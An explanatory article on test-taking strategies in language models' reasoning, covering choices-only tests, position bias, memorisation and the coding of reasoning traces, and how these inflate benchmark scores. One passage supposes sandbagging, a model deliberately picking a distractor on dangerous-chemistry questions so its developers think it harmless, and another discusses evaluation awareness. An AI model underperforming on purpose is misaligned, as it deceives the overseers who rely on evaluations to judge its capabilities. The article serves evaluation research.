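# Test-taking strategies in the reasoning of language models, and what they do to benchmark scores

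## Multiple-choice exams, test-taking strategies and reasoning traces

In a multiple-choice exam, the test-taker picks the right answer to each question from a short list. Researchers rely on this format to evaluate language models because a program can check thousands of a model's answers against an answer sheet without a human marker. A fixed set of such questions with a rule for scoring them is a *benchmark*. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) used three popular benchmarks: ARC, which tests grade-school science; MMLU, which covers 57 college subjects such as history and logic; and SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 fields, from engineering to law.

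Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about the exam rather than the subject. A model may rule out options that look absurd, guess what the examiner wanted to ask, or choose the option that differs from the rest. Students use the same strategies, and specialists in educational testing have argued about them since the 1950s, because a mark that comes from skill at exams is weak evidence of knowledge. The same concern now applies to models' benchmark scores.

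Take a simple question:

> A freight train covers 150 kilometres in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed?
>
> (A) 6 km/h  (B) 60 km/h  (C) 375 km/h  (D) 600 km/h

Test designers call the question text the *stem* and the four speeds the *options*. The correct option, B, is the *key*, and the wrong ones are *distractors*. *Chance accuracy*, the expected accuracy from picking a letter at random, is 25 percent on this item.

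A *reasoning model* is a language model that its developer has trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The text it writes, in whatever form the developer makes available, is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Two different traces could lead a model to the key in the train question. In one, the model writes that average speed is distance divided by time, divides 150 by 2.5, gets 60 and picks B. In the other, it writes that 6 km/h is too slow for a freight train and 375 and 600 are too fast, so the answer must be B. The model earns the mark either way, but in the second trace it does no division.

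That shortcut works because the distractors are absurd speeds for a freight train. The item writer had sensible reasons for choosing them: a pupil who multiplies instead of dividing gets 375, and one who misplaces the decimal point gets 6 or 600. But the shortcut would fail if the distractors were 50, 65 and 75. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) mentions implausibility among the common faults of distractors, along with inconsistent grammar and being defensible as a second answer. The first two faults help a shrewd test-taker, and the third hurts someone who knows the subject.

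Eliminating wrong options raises a test-taker's expected score even when more than one option remains. A test-taker who correctly discards *k* of *n* options and guesses among the rest succeeds with probability 1/(*n* − *k*), which is one half when two of four options are gone. Suppose a model can solve 40 questions outright on a 100-question exam with four options per question. Guessing blindly on the other 60 adds 15 marks on average, for a score of 55. If the model can first discard two distractors on each of those 60, its average score rises to 70, although it can solve no more questions than before.

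### What a score is meant to measure

Whether those extra 15 marks are a problem depends on what the exam is for. Psychologists call the ability or knowledge that a test's designers set out to measure a *construct*. *Validity* is how well evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. The standard definitions of both terms are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education.

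Validity in this sense is a property of a claim about the scores, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark itself valid or invalid. High marks on questions like the one about the train may be good evidence that a model can pick correct speeds from lists, but much weaker evidence that it can work out a speed for a railway dispatcher who offers no list.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two broad ways in which scores mislead. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he called *construct-irrelevant variance*. This variance can make scores too low or too high. If a history exam is written in needlessly difficult prose, poor readers get marks that understate their knowledge of history. Stray clues in the format of an item can raise scores by letting some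 people answer correctly without the ability being tested. Messick called this *construct-irrelevant easiness*, and the term fits the elimination trace well if the train question is meant to test division.

Messick warned that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue", and his example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas. One might well treat that skill as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what should be measured in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted in their standards. Similarly, the sense of how fast freight trains go that helps with the train question is irrelevant to a test of arithmetic but quite relevant to a test of everyday physical judgement.

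### Test-wiseness in human examinees

In educational measurement, skill at taking exams is called *test-wiseness*. *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000) traces the idea to Thorndike, who in 1951 described a shrewdness about when to guess and "a keen eye for secondary and extraneous cues". Thorndike thought that it generally made tests less valid. In the definition that later researchers quote most often, Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965) described test-wiseness as a person's capacity to use the characteristics and format of a test, or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. They added that it is logically independent of knowledge of the subject.

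Millman and his co-authors also sorted test-taking strategies into six families, in a taxonomy that Yang reprints in full. The first four families in the table below work regardless of who wrote the exam, while the last two require some familiarity with the examiner or the purpose of the test.

| Family | One of its principles | What it does for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Using time | Mark skipped questions so that they are easy to find again | Prevents needless losses |
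| Avoiding errors | Read the directions and the question carefully | Prevents needless losses |
| Guessing | Always guess if only right answers count | Gains extra marks |
| Deductive reasoning | Eliminate options known to be wrong and choose among the rest | Gains extra marks |
| Considering intent | Answer at the level of sophistication the examiner expects | Prevents needless losses |
| Using cues | Notice that this examiner makes keys longer than distractors | Gains extra marks |

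Pacing strategies don't carry over to a model that receives one question at a time. The families of strategies that gain extra marks carry over much better, and deductive reasoning includes some subtle ones. For instance, an examinee can reject two options that imply each other, since only one answer can be right, and can infer that at most one of two contradictory options is correct.

A later addition to the taxonomy, the *convergence* strategy, is to choose the option that has something in common with each of the others. Smith (1982) illustrated it with four options and no stem: before breakfast, on a full stomach, with meals, and before going to bed. The key is "before breakfast", which is a time of day like "before going to bed" and concerns food like the other two. The strategy can work because item writers make distractors plausible by giving each some resemblance to the correct answer.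 According to Yang's account, adults who saw only the options of such items picked the key more often than chance. On a verbal section of the SAT, the American college admission test, high-school students whom Smith had trained in convergence also outscored students who had learned other test-taking skills.

The claim that test-wiseness is independent of subject knowledge has not held up so well. Rogers and Bateson challenged it in 1991. On their model, a test-wise examinee first tries to answer from ordinary knowledge. If that fails, the examinee tries the strategies one by one, looking for a cue in the item that one of them can exploit. Recognising the cue takes partial knowledge of the subject. For example, one has to know a little about freight trains to see that 375 km/h is an absurd speed for one. They concluded that students with both exam skill and some knowledge do better on such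 items than students with exam skill but little knowledge, or with some knowledge but no exam skill.

Yang's own study supports the same conclusion. He tested 390 Chinese candidates for the TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language, and used expert judgement and statistical analysis to identify items open to test-wise answering. Between 48 and 64 percent of the listening and reading items were open to it, and candidates scored higher on these than on the rest. That gap is weak evidence on its own, because the two groups contain different questions and one may have been easier. Yang's interviews provide stronger evidence. He had 40 candidates talk through their answers, and those who were good at using cues also knew more about the material.

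Test-wiseness seems to be a fairly stable skill, not just luck. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-item tests that target six cues, including the length of the correct option and its resemblance to the stem. The 39 new medical students who took both tests averaged about 65 percent on each, and their scores on the two correlated at 0.68. Measurement specialists treat test-wiseness as a source of systematic error because, unlike luck, its effect does not average out over a long exam.

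### Strategies that use the subject and strategies that bypass it

Researchers in language testing use a finer division. Chen (2018), in *Understanding Test Response Process*, sorts the strategies of people taking a reading test into three kinds:

- **Comprehending meaning:** the examinee uses language skill to understand the text, for example by working out the main ideas of the whole passage.
- **Maximising the score:** the examinee relies on partial understanding or on other clues in the test, for example by guessing an answer from the wording of another question.
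- **Test-wiseness:** the examinee looks for an answer without really reading for comprehension, for example by choosing an option because it repeats an important word from the passage.

In Chen's scheme, "test-wiseness" covers only strategies that bypass the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure. The term was broader in the 1965 taxonomy, where it included everything from time management to logical elimination.

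Chen, Wu and Stone asked people who had just finished an easy reading task and a harder one which strategies they had used. Weaker readers tended to add score-maximising and test-wiseness strategies when the text became difficult. Those who used only comprehension strategies on both tasks scored highest on the harder one. Chen takes this as a reason to study English instead of test-taking tricks. It may be, but strong readers need tricks less, so the comparison cannot show that the tricks were useless to the people who used them.

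Elimination is the hardest strategy to classify. In *The Coming of Age for Research on Test-Taking Strategies*, Cohen puts it under "test management", a middle category for responding meaningfully to the items, provided that the examinee rejects options because of what the passage means. He puts matching a key word between passage and option under test-wiseness. Al Fraidan (2024) objects in *Beyond the Bubble* that such categories overlap. A student who uses knowledge of word meanings to exclude distractors in a vocabulary test is saving time and finding the answer simultaneously, using the very knowledge the test is meant to measure. The objection is sound, because a label such as "elimination" describes what the examinee did with the options but not what knowledge the examinee used to do it.

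A definition for language models therefore has to be broad. A *test-taking strategy* is a way of choosing an answer that uses the format or setting of the exam, with or without subject knowledge. The strategy is *explicit* when it is stated in the trace. The trace in which the model discards three speeds and keeps the fourth contains an explicit strategy, while the trace that contains only the division does not. The absurd distractors may also have influenced the answer in the second trace without being mentioned there.

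The traces that Balepur and colleagues collected include clear examples of models using subject knowledge and of models using surface features. In these examples, the models saw only the options, without the stem. One model rejected an option because spiders do not eat grass and rabbits do not eat mice. This is elimination, and it relies on the knowledge of food chains that a grade-school science test should measure. In another trace, the model favoured the answer 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. That choice relied on a surface feature, called a *shallow cue*, and required no science.

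Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered a question about exothermic reactions, which give off heat, by picking the odd one out. The question asked which object could best demonstrate such a reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model chose the car engine, which is correct, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is equally correct, the model took the glass bottle to be the odd one out and got the question wrong. Its original success therefore did not come from knowing chemistry, although one item can't show how often this happens. Such cues are also unreliable, since the correct answer in Smith's breakfast example was the option most like the others, and here it was the one least like them.

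Where a remark appears in the trace also matters. When the models could see the whole question, Balepur and colleagues still found remarks that looked like shortcuts, such as a comment that some of the speeds offered were "too fast" for a turtle. These remarks usually came after the model had solved the problem, so they served as checks and did not select the answer, though the same remark at the start of a trace might have.

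### Memorisation, position bias, evaluation awareness and underperformance

Several other things can separate a model's score from its ability, and it is easy to confuse them with test-taking strategies.

The most familiar is memorisation. If the train question and its answer were in a model's training data, the model may output B because it has seen the pair before, without doing the division or using the options. Messick treats familiar material as another kind of construct-irrelevant easiness, as when a musician's sight-reading exam uses a piece the musician already plays well. Evidence from models gives another reason to distinguish memorisation from test-taking strategies. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, tested ten language models. They scored higher on contaminated questions (those that had probably leaked into training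 data) and lower on questions that broke two or more rules of good item-writing. These are averages over different sets of questions, so differences in difficulty may partly explain the results. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that badly written questions are always easier to get right.

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears. A model biased towards A will choose A too often, whatever the text says. Shuffling the options exposes the bias, because the model tends to choose the same letter even when the text beside it changes. The 1965 taxonomy includes a related strategy, in which an examinee notices that a certain teacher likes to put the correct answer in the middle and guesses accordingly. That examinee is making an inference from a cue, whereas position bias involves no such inference. The two can be hard to distinguish, however. In one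 check, Balepur and colleagues gave a model an item in which options C and D were both "an electron". The model could not separate them and wrote that it would take C because it came first. Under the definition above, this counts as a weak explicit strategy, because the trace stated that position decided the answer.

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, define *evaluation awareness* as systematic shifts in length, caution and formatting when a model infers that someone is testing it. They gave one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks in two wordings, one like an exam and the other like an ordinary request from a user. The exam-like wording lengthened the traces by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, but improved accuracy little or inconsistently. This shows that the wording changed the style, but not that the model recognised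 a test, since a request to "show your work" is likely to produce longer answers anyway. A model could also write that a question looks like part of a benchmark and then solve it by plain division. Awareness becomes a test-taking strategy only when the model uses it to choose among the options, for example by reasoning that examiners seldom ask about the obvious answer.

Unlike a test-wise student, a model that is *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, tries to choose wrong answers, so its score understates what it can do. For example, a model that can solve a question about dangerous chemistry might mark a distractor so that its developers will think it harmless. It might draw on the same knowledge of exams as the student, since the most convincing wrong answer is the distractor that a half-informed person would choose.

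## Answering when the question is withheld

A *choices-only test* gives a model the answer options for every item in a benchmark but withholds the questions. For the train question, the model would see only the four speeds, 6, 60, 375 and 600 km/h, and have to choose one. It would have no distance or time to divide, so one might expect it to score 25 percent over many such items. When a model scores well above chance, evaluators usually conclude that it is exploiting flaws in the options, such as absurd distractors, and that the same flaws inflate its ordinary score.

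The test comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 several groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Such a classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label. But Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, recount that one of them beat that strategy by 35 percentage points. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, mention the words "no", "sleeping" and "cat", which were common in hypotheses written to contradict a premise. Researchers call such clues *artifacts* and a model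 that gets only part of the input a *partial-input baseline*.

### The first tests on language models

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed that language models could often answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, without special training. They gave each model between 5 and 25 solved examples in this choices-only format, followed by the options of a new item. The tests were ARC, MMLU and the commonsense test HellaSwag, and the models were LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2, all open. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most frequent answer letter. LLaMA-2 beat it by the most, scoring 0.585 on HellaSwag, 33 percentage points above the baseline. HellaSwag is the only one of the three tests in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may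 have revealed which answers were correct.

They then tested three explanations, starting with memorisation. They kept the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the correct answer four times, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Scores rose slightly above the baseline in only one case. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the letters, although the test would not have detected a model that remembered the wording of an answer but not its position.

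Another possibility was that some options look correct on their own, whatever stands beside them. To test this, the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true. They converted the verdicts into a score that is comparable with ordinary accuracy. If *T* is the set of options that the model accepts, then

- the score is 1/|*T*| when the key is in *T*, because the model would have to guess among the accepted options;
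- the score is 0 when *T* contains only distractors;
- the score is 0.25 when *T* is empty, because the model would have to guess among all four.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they saw each option alone than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing options. But Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options on HellaSwag, which suggests that individual options were enough there.

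The last explanation was that models infer the missing question from the options. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was about the same as in the plain choices-only test. In 11 of 12 cases, the model did better with its own question than with a random one from the benchmark. The researchers also examined 43 ARC items on which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and used it to reach the correct answer. Of these questions, 42 percent had the same meaning as the original.

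Reconstructing a hidden question is much more impressive than spotting an odd option. The experiment shows that models can do it when told to, but it is less clear that they do it unprompted. The two procedures succeeded on overlapping sets of items, but the agreement was only moderate, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What reasoning adds

These models answered with a letter straight away. In the later study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models from six families on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the question text, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. Every model scored well above chance when given only the options, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.557 on ARC.

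Reasoning significantly raised choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 pairs of model and dataset, or 42 percent, though Balepur and colleagues describe this as "half the time" in the published abstract. Reasoning helped more often when models had the full question. They count 27 such improvements in their introduction and 25 significant ones in their results. The larger number may include gains too small to be significant, but they report 15 for choices-only in both places, so one of the two figures could be a mistake.

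The gap between a model's scores with and without the question stem also depended on the benchmark. On ARC and MMLU, models did far better with the stem. On SuperGPQA's graduate questions, three of the weaker models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored almost as well without the stem as with it when they did not reason, but the gap widened when they did.

Longer reasoning only slightly improved accuracy when models saw just the answer choices. As the researchers raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its traces grew much longer but its accuracy rose only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet followed the same pattern. But longer traces did not significantly help these models with full questions either, so the small gain may reflect the effort setting more than the missing question.

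Training produced similar results. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5 Instruct with 3 billion parameters, in two ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* taught it to output the correct answer directly. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded it for reasoning traces that ended in the correct answer. Both versions beat chance without the stem. The version trained to reason was not much better at this, though it improved more on full questions. The comparison is preliminary and covers only this one model.

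### Letting the model decline, and telling it to guess

A model that has no question might reasonably refuse to answer. Balepur and colleagues gave six of the models a fifth option, "I don't know", on ARC and MMLU. Accuracy fell in 17 of 24 comparisons and rose in the other 7, although they report a consistent drop of a few points. Every drop was smaller than five points and no score was below 0.37, so the models evidently usually guessed instead of choosing "I don't know", and guessed well.

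Their prompt may have encouraged this, because it told models to use "any strategy necessary" to find the answer. The researchers therefore repeated the choices-only test with the standard multiple-choice prompt from Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK AI Security Institute. The table shows accuracy on ARC.

| Model | "Any strategy" prompt, no reasoning | "Any strategy" prompt, reasoning | Inspect prompt, no reasoning | Inspect prompt, reasoning |
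|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.453 | 0.484 | 0.454 | 0.413 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.501 | 0.535 | 0.493 | 0.491 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.464 | 0.529 | 0.479 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.433 | 0.444 | 0.426 | 0.420 |
| Command R | 0.453 | 0.444 | 0.486 | 0.459 |

Every score is far above 0.25 under both prompts, so the basic finding does not depend on the wording, but the benefit of reasoning seems to. Across ARC and MMLU together, reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons with the researchers' own prompt and in only 3 of 12 with the Inspect prompt. Many of these differences are a point or two, which is within sampling error for 1,000 questions. But the pattern fits the researchers' observation in the traces that models using reasoning declined to answer more often under the Inspect prompt. The figure of 15 gains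 in 36 therefore depends in part on an instruction to guess. Since the two prompts differ in more than one phrase, the experiment can't isolate the effect of "any strategy necessary".

### A legal exam and a filter that did not hold

If a model can answer some items without the question, an obvious remedy is to delete them. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine's judicial qualification commission had published for appellate court candidates. One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which does not match the civil code.

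Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, as the filter, showing it each item's options eight times in random orders without the question. Ovcharov discarded every item that Haiku answered correctly at least five times, because random guessing would do so on only 2.7 percent of items. Haiku's overall accuracy was 0.383, with its correct answers concentrated on certain items. It answered 1,419 items correctly all eight times, where chance predicts fewer than one, and it never answered 3,517 items correctly.

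The filter left 8,128 items, on which Haiku scored 0.204, below chance. Other models still scored higher on these items without the question. GPT-5.6 scored 0.515, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.320, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, scored 0.292.

### Separating content from position

Llama's result is misleading. The correct answer was A on 29 percent of items, and the model chose A on 92 percent, so position bias alone lifted its score above chance.

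Ovcharov's control removes this effect by placing the key in each slot in turn. Suppose that an item has *k* options and that the model picks slot *j* with probability *q*<sub>*j*</sub>, whatever the options say. When the key is in slot *j*, the model is right exactly when it picks slot *j*, so its accuracy *a*<sub>*j*</sub> equals *q*<sub>*j*</sub>. The model always picks one of the *k* slots, so these probabilities add up to one, and therefore

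> (*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*k*</sub>) / *k* = (*q*<sub>1</sub> + … + *q*<sub>*k*</sub>) / *k* = 1/*k*.

For instance, a model with Llama's letter preferences would score 0.92 with the key at A, 0 at B, 0.07 at C and 0.01 at D. The four accuracies add up to 1, so their mean is 0.25, however uneven the preferences. If the mean differs from 1/*k* by more than sampling error, the text of the options must have influenced the choices. A mean of 1/*k* does not rule out such influence, because a model that favors the key on some items and a distractor on others could also produce it.

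Ovcharov ran this control on 400 of the surviving items. Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred the last slot: its accuracy was 0.122 with the key at A and 0.650 with the key at D. But its mean accuracy across the four positions was 0.357, above the 0.25 expected by chance, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and a mean of 0.502. Amazon's Nova Pro had a mean of 0.271, which is not distinguishable from chance.

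Rotating every key for every model would have required many more runs, so Ovcharov used an approximation for the full set of 8,128 items. If *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of keys in slot *j*, a model's letter habits alone should produce an accuracy equal to the sum of *q*<sub>*j*</sub>*g*<sub>*j*</sub> over all slots. Subtracting this from the model's actual accuracy leaves the *excess* that comes from content. By this estimate, letter habits alone would give Llama an accuracy of 0.287, which leaves an excess of 0.005.

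Only four of the 18 models not used in the filtering gained much from content: GPT-5.6 (an excess of 0.265), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.240), GPT-5.4 (0.105) and Sonnet 4.6 (0.081). The excess for the other 14 was at or below 0.031. The four models come from three developers, so the filter's failure is not limited to one company's models.

The exam has been public since July 2024, so the strongest models may have seen it in training. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce its wording, which nobody could derive from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4 percent, so some exposure is plausible. But when the question was withheld, the models answered these items no more accurately than the rest. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole excess, although testing a model as strong as GPT-5.6 with training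 data from before July 2024 would give better evidence.

The strong models' advantage did not come from reasoning at length either. When Ovcharov told Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 0.738 to 0.805 with the question and from 0.343 to 0.388 without it, though the second change could be noise. DeepSeek R1 used well over a thousand tokens on each item and stayed close to chance.

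### Why filtering against one model does not protect against the next

Haiku's filter did find questionable items. On a sample of those it rejected, 11 of 12 other models scored between 0.518 and 0.789 without the question. But the filter keeps an item if Haiku does not consistently choose one option or if it favours a distractor, so any clue that Haiku cannot use stays in the exam. For example, a model with better recall of the civil code may identify "minor" transactions as the kind children can perform, even if Haiku is just as likely to choose "various".

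The filter also puts models that resemble Haiku at a disadvantage, because they tend to choose the same distractors. GPT-5.6 chose the same answer as Haiku on 35 percent of items, while most other models did so on 42 to 53 percent. Ovcharov found that models that agreed with Haiku more often tended to lose more from the filtering, although the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.58 without Llama. A filtered exam may therefore rank models partly by how much they differ from the model used to filter it.

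Ovcharov acknowledges that this evidence comes from one exam and one filter model. He recommends filtering with several models from different developers and accepting that fewer items will survive. That should help, but a panel of models can still remove only the clues that its members can use.

He also tried replacing the distractors with correct answers from other items, so that every option was real law. Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 0.386 to 0.168. The change overcorrected, since a score reliably below chance also shows that the options contain information about the key. Anyone who knew the pattern could avoid the options such a model prefers.

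The format of the options made a much larger difference. Ovcharov gave GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the same test on 1,655 four-option items from LEXam, a benchmark drawn from Swiss university law exams. Both scored 0.228, slightly below chance. In these items, the stem lists several statements and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". Without the stem, these options have no legal content, whereas each option in the Ukrainian exam is a claim a reader can judge on its own.

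Ovcharov concludes that option format determines whether the problem can arise. The mechanism is convincing, but a comparison of two exams is weak evidence for such a general rule. Options that refer to numbered statements can still form patterns. For example, the convergence strategy would favour "i and iii" if the other options were "i and ii", "iii and iv" and "i and v", because it shares a statement with each. The results show only that neither model benefited from such patterns in LEXam.

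### From a choices-only score to an inflated benchmark

The usual argument that choices-only success undermines a benchmark can be set out in four steps:

1. A model that beats chance without the stem, after a control for letter habits, is using information in the options.
2. That information is a flaw in the items and has nothing to do with what the benchmark is meant to measure.
3. The model relies on the same information when it also has the stem.
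4. Its ordinary score therefore overstates its ability.

There is strong evidence that the options themselves contain information about the correct answer. Results from many models, several benchmarks and different prompts support this, and Ovcharov's control rules out option position as the explanation for the strongest models' performance.

Whether the information is a flaw depends on the item. The car engine among kitchen objects was a flaw, because choosing it took no chemistry. Rejecting "various everyday transactions", however, takes some knowledge of the civil code, which is part of what an exam for judges should test. Inferring a hidden question also takes knowledge, and the traces in the study of reasoning models show this strategy and others that use subject knowledge, along with shallow cues. But a candidate who can recognise a true statement of law may be unable to say which rule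 applies to a given case, so an exam that rewards recognition would measure something relevant but narrower than its designers intended.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a model relies on these clues when it has the whole question. Srikanth and Rudinger questioned the same claim for natural language inference. They imagined a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaway clues. A person who sees only half of each example has to use the clues, but one who sees complete examples may still learn to do the task properly.

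They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on full examples. They took hypotheses that a simpler model could label correctly from partial or superficial information and rewrote the accompanying premises so that the correct labels changed. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally went with a premise about a lush green field, which contradicts it. In the edited premise she is crossing the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that uses only the hypothesis gives the same answer both times, so one of its answers must be wrong.

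RoBERTa got at least 75 percent of the edited examples right in seven of the eight kinds of label change. It got only 42 percent right when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment", so its use of the premise was uneven. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring part of its input but don't prove that it does.

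Elazar and colleagues tested the point more widely, on ten datasets covering four kinds of task. They replaced one part of an example with the same part of another example chosen at random, and counted how often the model changed its answer, as it should when the two parts are unrelated. Models did not always rely on the clues that partial-input baselines had found, but their reliance varied with the dataset. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the replaced part as it saw more worked examples, even though its accuracy on ordinary questions rose. The objection therefore doesn't show that every model avoids these clues, and each case has to be tested.

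Elazar and colleagues also explain that removing part of the input is a poor test of what a model normally does, because an incomplete input is unlike those the model was trained for and may change its behavior. This applies to the choices-only test, in which the model is told that the question is missing and asked to answer anyway. A model that looks for an odd one out then might never do so when it has the question and can divide 150 by 2.5.

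A better test for the train question would keep the options and change the stem. If the train covers 150 kilometres in a quarter of an hour, its average speed is 600 km/h and the correct answer is D. That speed is implausible for a freight train, so a model that relies on which speeds look plausible will still choose 60 km/h, while a model that divides distance by time will choose D.

Even without such a test, comparing the two scores sets a limit on how much the options alone can explain. GPT-5.6 scored 0.958 with the question and 0.524 without it on the same 400 legal items, so it must have needed the question for at least 43 percent of them. On the items it answered correctly both times, it may have used the question, the options or both. A small gap, as with the three weaker models on SuperGPQA, is more worrying, but it can also mean that a model tried to use the question and couldn't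 solve the problem.

The choices-only score therefore does not show how many marks a model would lose if it had the question but no options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* makes that comparison directly.

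## How strategies are identified in reasoning traces

A choices-only score measures how often a model picks the correct answer without seeing the question, but not how it does so. To find out how, researchers read the reasoning traces and label passages by strategy, using categories defined in a written codebook. Education researchers have long used this method, called *qualitative coding*, on recordings of people thinking aloud as they take an exam.

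### Think-aloud studies of exam candidates

In a *think-aloud* study, participants say whatever goes through their minds as they work. For *Exploring Clinical Reasoning Strategies and Test-Taking Behaviors* (2014), Heist, Gonzalo and colleagues recorded 13 medical trainees thinking aloud as they answered six multiple-choice questions, each based on a patient's case. One trainee said too little to analyse, which left 12 transcripts.

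Two researchers independently read the first ten usable transcripts, noted recurring behaviours, and discussed them until they agreed on a list of 12. They then analysed the last two transcripts to check for new behaviours and found none. They did not read earlier work on exam behaviour until after the initial coding, so that it would not influence what they noticed. They then sorted the 12 behaviours into clinical reasoning, test-taking, or both. Finally, they rechecked the transcripts to confirm which behaviours each one contained, and settled disagreements by discussion.

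Two of the behaviours had no counterpart in a clinic. Some trainees read the question and options before the patient's case, and some asked themselves what the examiner wanted, in about 11 percent of responses. Elimination was as hard to classify here as in language tests. Heist and colleagues listed it under both headings but leaned towards calling it a test-taking strategy, because a doctor with a real patient has no list of diagnoses to narrow down. The trainees with the highest scores on a national licensing exam ruled out options on 92 percent of questions, against 17 percent for those with the lowest, but the 92 percent comes from two people answering six questions each.

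People don't say everything they think, and they are especially likely to leave quick judgements unspoken. Researchers can reduce the guesswork by planting a cue in a test and listening for signs that people use it. In *A Qualitative Exploration of Student Cognition*, 30 students talked through 14 questions on histology, the study of tissues. The researchers had put information in some questions that helped with others, and they coded whether students noticed and used it. Because they already knew where each cue was, the coding depended less on their interpretation.

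Thinking aloud might also change how people solve problems. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. In the study, 640 people were asked to think aloud and 60 others got the puzzles without that instruction. On the same puzzles, those asked to think aloud solved 49 percent and the others solved 53 percent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to the average response. But the same puzzles were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that thinking aloud had changed how people solved them.

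### Coding a trace step by step

Researchers can code a model's traces in much the same way:

1. Choose a sample of traces that includes both correct and incorrect answers, since otherwise there is no way to tell whether a strategy goes with success.
2. Read the traces and note recurring ways of reaching an answer.
3. Write a codebook that gives each one a name, a definition and an example, with rules for borderline cases.
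4. Reread every trace with the finished codebook, because the definitions will have shifted since the first reading.
5. Ask a second person to label some of the traces without seeing the first person's labels.
6. Count the traces that contain each code.

Suppose that a model sees only the four speeds from the train question (6, 60, 375 and 600 km/h) and writes this invented trace before answering B:

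> These are all speeds, so the question probably asks how fast some vehicle travels. 6 km/h is walking pace and 600 km/h is the speed of an airliner. 375 is the only one that isn't a six followed by zeros, so it looks out of place. That leaves 60.

A coder might label it as follows.

| Passage | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "the question probably asks how fast some vehicle travels" | Inferring the question | The model proposes a stem that would fit the options |
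| "walking pace ... an airliner" | Elimination | The model rejects two options using knowledge of real speeds |
| "the only one that isn't a six followed by zeros" | Shallow cue | The model rejects an option because of how its digits look |
| "That leaves 60" | None | The model states its conclusion, which matches its answer |

Two coders would be most likely to disagree about the third label, because noticing that one option differs from the rest can take real knowledge. In Balepur and colleagues' codebook, a remark that three of the options are non-renewable resources counts as naming properties of the options, which they consider a legitimate skill. But they call it shallow to choose the car engine as the only non-kitchen item. Both remarks pick out the odd one out, so coders need a rule for telling them apart. A reasonable rule is to ask whether seeing the difference takes knowledge that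 the exam is meant to test. By that rule, the remark about 375 is shallow.

The invented trace counts once under each of three codes, so the percentages for the codes can add up to more than 100. The counts don't show which strategy decided the answer. In this trace, the model removed two options by elimination and the third with the shallow cue, and it needed both strategies to arrive at 60.

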